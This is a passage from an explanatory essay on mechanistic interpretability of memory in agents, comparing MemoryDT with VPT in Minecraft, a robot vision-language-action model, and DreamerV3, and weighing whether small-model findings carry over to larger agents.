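One of their own tests shows why that caution is needed. They fed VPT the first frame of an episode 1,000 times in a row, and one head still attended to every fourth frame. The frames were identical, so this pattern can't show that the head had found something important in the ones it attended to.

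They also inserted a single image of the inventory screen. One head attended mainly to that frame for as long as it stayed in memory. The action probabilities still differed by about 0.1% after the frame had left the 128-frame window. VPT can therefore retain traces of frames from outside its nominal window through stored activations.

A simpler test shows that VPT depends on its memory. When Jucys and colleagues reset the memory at every step, the agent could barely chop one log and could not craft anything. But the reset removed all past information at once and gave the network an unusual internal state, so the test doesn't show whether the key-frames mattered. Patching one key-frame's activations between two otherwise matched episodes would be closer to Bloom's cue experiment.

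Matched episodes are hard to produce in Minecraft. Each run takes about 15 minutes of processor time, and the agent samples its actions from its predicted probabilities. The experimenters once needed more than 500 episodes to reproduce an odd behaviour. They avoided this problem by replaying a fixed recording of 300 frames, so the network received the same images every time.

At every frame of this recording, they set each of the 8,192 attention-head outputs to zero, one at a time. This changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain. They argued that the conversion of logits to probabilities didn't explain the result, because differences in log probability showed almost the same pattern.

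That check is weaker than it seems when an attack is nearly certain. Suppose the probability of attacking is 0.9999 and an ablation lowers the logit for attacking by 1 relative to not attacking. The probability falls only to about 0.9997, and its logarithm hardly changes either. Starting from 0.5, the same ablation would lower the probability to 0.27. The logit difference, which is the measure used for MemoryDT, would fall by 1 in both cases, so it would be a better test here. The methods carry over to VPT with the same pitfalls.

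### Erasing a robot's memory of a colour

A robot model provides a clearer test of whether a remembered cue affects behaviour. *μVLA* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its main component is a language model with about 7 billion parameters, thousands of times as many as MemoryDT has. The researchers added 64 memory tokens, which the network updates at every step and passes to the next.

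In the RememberColor5 task, the robot sees a coloured cube for the first few steps. The cube then disappears, and the table stays empty until several candidate cubes appear. The robot has to select the one with the original colour. In a trained model, the researchers changed the memory tokens and measured success over 100 episodes:

| Memory tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.94 |
| Fixed after the first step | 0.36 |
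| Replaced with random noise | 0.09 |
| Set to zero | 0.00 |

The network depends on these tokens. A comparable model without them scored 0.09, but it scored 0.96 when it also received the first image at every step, so the missing colour accounts for most of the difficulty.

The drop to zero probably overstates how much the normal score depends on the colour alone, because setting the tokens to zero seems to disrupt other behaviour as well. A robot that had forgotten only the colour would still sometimes succeed by luck, and even the model trained without memory had a 9% success rate. The 36% success rate with fixed memory is more informative. It suggests that the first update had already stored something about the colour, but that the network also needs the later updates.

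*μVLA* supports causal tests of memory at a much larger scale and shows that a robot working from images can depend on a stored cue. It doesn't test how MemoryDT retrieves the cue, because the robot cannot attend directly to its first observation. The cube's colour has to survive a series of memory updates, as in the recurrent models for long corridors. The researchers didn't look for a single direction that represented colour, or swap the memory between episodes with different cubes to see whether the robot's choice changed.

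When all five training colours were replaced with new ones, the small model still succeeded 48% of the time, so its code for the cue seems partly general. Longer delays were a greater problem. After training with one to five steps in each phase of the task, the model lost about three quarters of its recall when the phases lasted 20 steps.

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) studies this kind of memory in DreamerV3, a recurrent reinforcement learning agent that learns a model of its environment. Sobotka extracted subnetworks that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters, and used them to edit the agent's behaviour with an average success rate of 90%.

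Sobotka's finding that a small subnetwork of DreamerV3 can do the task is encouraging for anyone looking for circuits, especially after Bloom found the processing in his gridworld models spread across many components. But that subnetwork may differ from the mechanism the full network normally uses. Sobotka also found that the extracted circuits could improve undertrained models when he applied them as masks, so choosing which parameters to keep can itself add to what a network learned in training. An experimenter could test whether DreamerV3 needs the circuit by removing those parameters and keeping all the others. Neither result would show how MemoryDT uses attention, because DreamerV3's memory is recurrent.

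### A villager mistaken for a tree

Bloom and Bailey used MemoryDT's embeddings to predict which objects it would misidentify. Jucys and colleagues found a comparable mistake in VPT by starting from the fact that vision models often recognise objects by incidental features. They placed villagers in brown clothes under tree leaves, but the villagers ran away and the agent stopped responding to them. They then trapped a villager between four invisible blocks, with leaves and logs above it. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which took around 20 punches.

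In both the villager case and MemoryDT's decoys, an unusual combination of familiar objects triggers a response learned for something else. The villager case supports deliberately changing the environment to expose such errors. But it gives no evidence that the instruction-feature analysis would work on VPT, because the experimenters didn't predict the mistake from a feature or an attention head and didn't identify a "tree trunk" feature afterwards.

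MemoryDT's input also makes this kind of prediction unusually easy, because an experimenter can pick a decoy from a list of separate vectors and add it exactly. An image has no such list, since moving the villager or changing the light alters many pixels at once. The convolutional network then combines those pixels before the transformer receives them.

The experimenters also tried simply blocking any attack unless the agent was at least 99% certain. In a preliminary test, VPT left the villager alone and still made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck while trying to dig. The remedy didn't use a feature specific to the error, so it also blocked actions the agent needed.

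### Conditioning tokens and circuits

None of these agents receives a requested return, so studying them doesn't test how MemoryDT switches between success and failure. The nearest case is STEVE-1, which adds written instructions to VPT. Jucys and colleagues easily got STEVE-1 to chop village houses, but they did not trace how the instruction affected its actions.

An instruction may also work differently from a return. A reader commenting on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* asked why the return was not just another input token. Bloom replied that it was one, but that it was unusually predictive because it came from the outcome of the recorded episode. A written instruction describes what an agent should do, not whether the recorded agent succeeded. A network may therefore be less likely to reverse its behaviour in response to an instruction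 than to a return of 0.

The evidence for a shared circuit is even weaker. Researchers have not fully mapped a circuit in MemoryDT that they could look for in other models, and the other studies suggest that circuits vary with small changes in design. The models Stan and Terry learned the same task but represented connections differently and used different numbers of heads to build them. Fang and Rajan found different strategies in the same architecture when the environment changed. In *μVLA*, changing only how many steps the training signal passed back through memory lowered the success rate on the colour task from 0.93 to between 0.35 and 0.40.

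Jucys and colleagues make the same point about their own work, comparing themselves to a behavioural biology lab with a single rat. They expect that retraining VPT from different random weights could change its response to the villager.

Language models also retrieve information from earlier tokens. In a well-known example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Jucys and colleagues note that researchers identified such heads in GPT-2 by giving it repeated random sequences. MemoryDT's task differs because the model must retrieve the cue and then compare it with two targets at the choice point. Induction heads therefore show that retrieval by attention also occurs outside small gridworld models, but not that language models represent or use a cue as MemoryDT does.

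### Is so small a model worth studying?

In a comment on *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Charlie Steiner called the project "cool" but doubted that work on such a small model was interesting for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He asked what would change in a larger model, and thought that editing features directly might work the same way.

Bloom replied that the answer depends on whether small and large models follow the same principles, whether small models help reveal them, and whether knowing them is useful. He expected insights to transfer because MemoryDT resembles language models in architecture and training, and has over a million parameters, more than many toy models. He expected the general method to stay much the same for larger models, with sparse autoencoders used to find features, but researchers would know less about the training data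 and the circuits would be more complicated. He was also less confident than Steiner about direct edits, because features might overlap or occupy more than one direction.

The maze study bears out much of Bloom's forecast. Sparse autoencoders found features that the experimenters could edit, and Stan's extra semicolon feature was the sort of complication he had in mind. The similarity argument is weaker for the other agents. DreamerV3 isn't a transformer, and the transformers themselves differ from MemoryDT in important ways:

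| Model | Input | Training | Access to the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryDT | Exact list of objects on a grid | Predict recorded actions | Attention over nine timesteps |
| Stan and Terry | Text description of a maze | Predict the tokens of a solution | Attention over the full text |
| Fang and Rajan's model | Record of exploration | Predict the best action | Attention over the full record |
| VPT | Game images | Imitate people, then reinforcement learning | Attention over 128 frames |
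| *μVLA* | Camera images and an instruction | Imitate robot demonstrations | Updated memory tokens |

Parameter count alone doesn't determine whether the findings carry over, either. MemoryDT's task has only four variants, so even a much larger network trained on it might solve it without developing the mechanisms that a varied environment requires.

Steiner is right to doubt that MemoryDT's results show how a large agent works, since none of these studies took a specific prediction from MemoryDT and tested it in a larger agent. But Bloom has the better argument on whether small models are useful for developing methods. In MemoryDT, an experimenter can edit one cue and know which turn should follow, so it is easy to tell when a method gives the wrong answer. In Minecraft, the correct answer is often unknown, so a misleading attention map or a poor choice of measure is much harder to notice.
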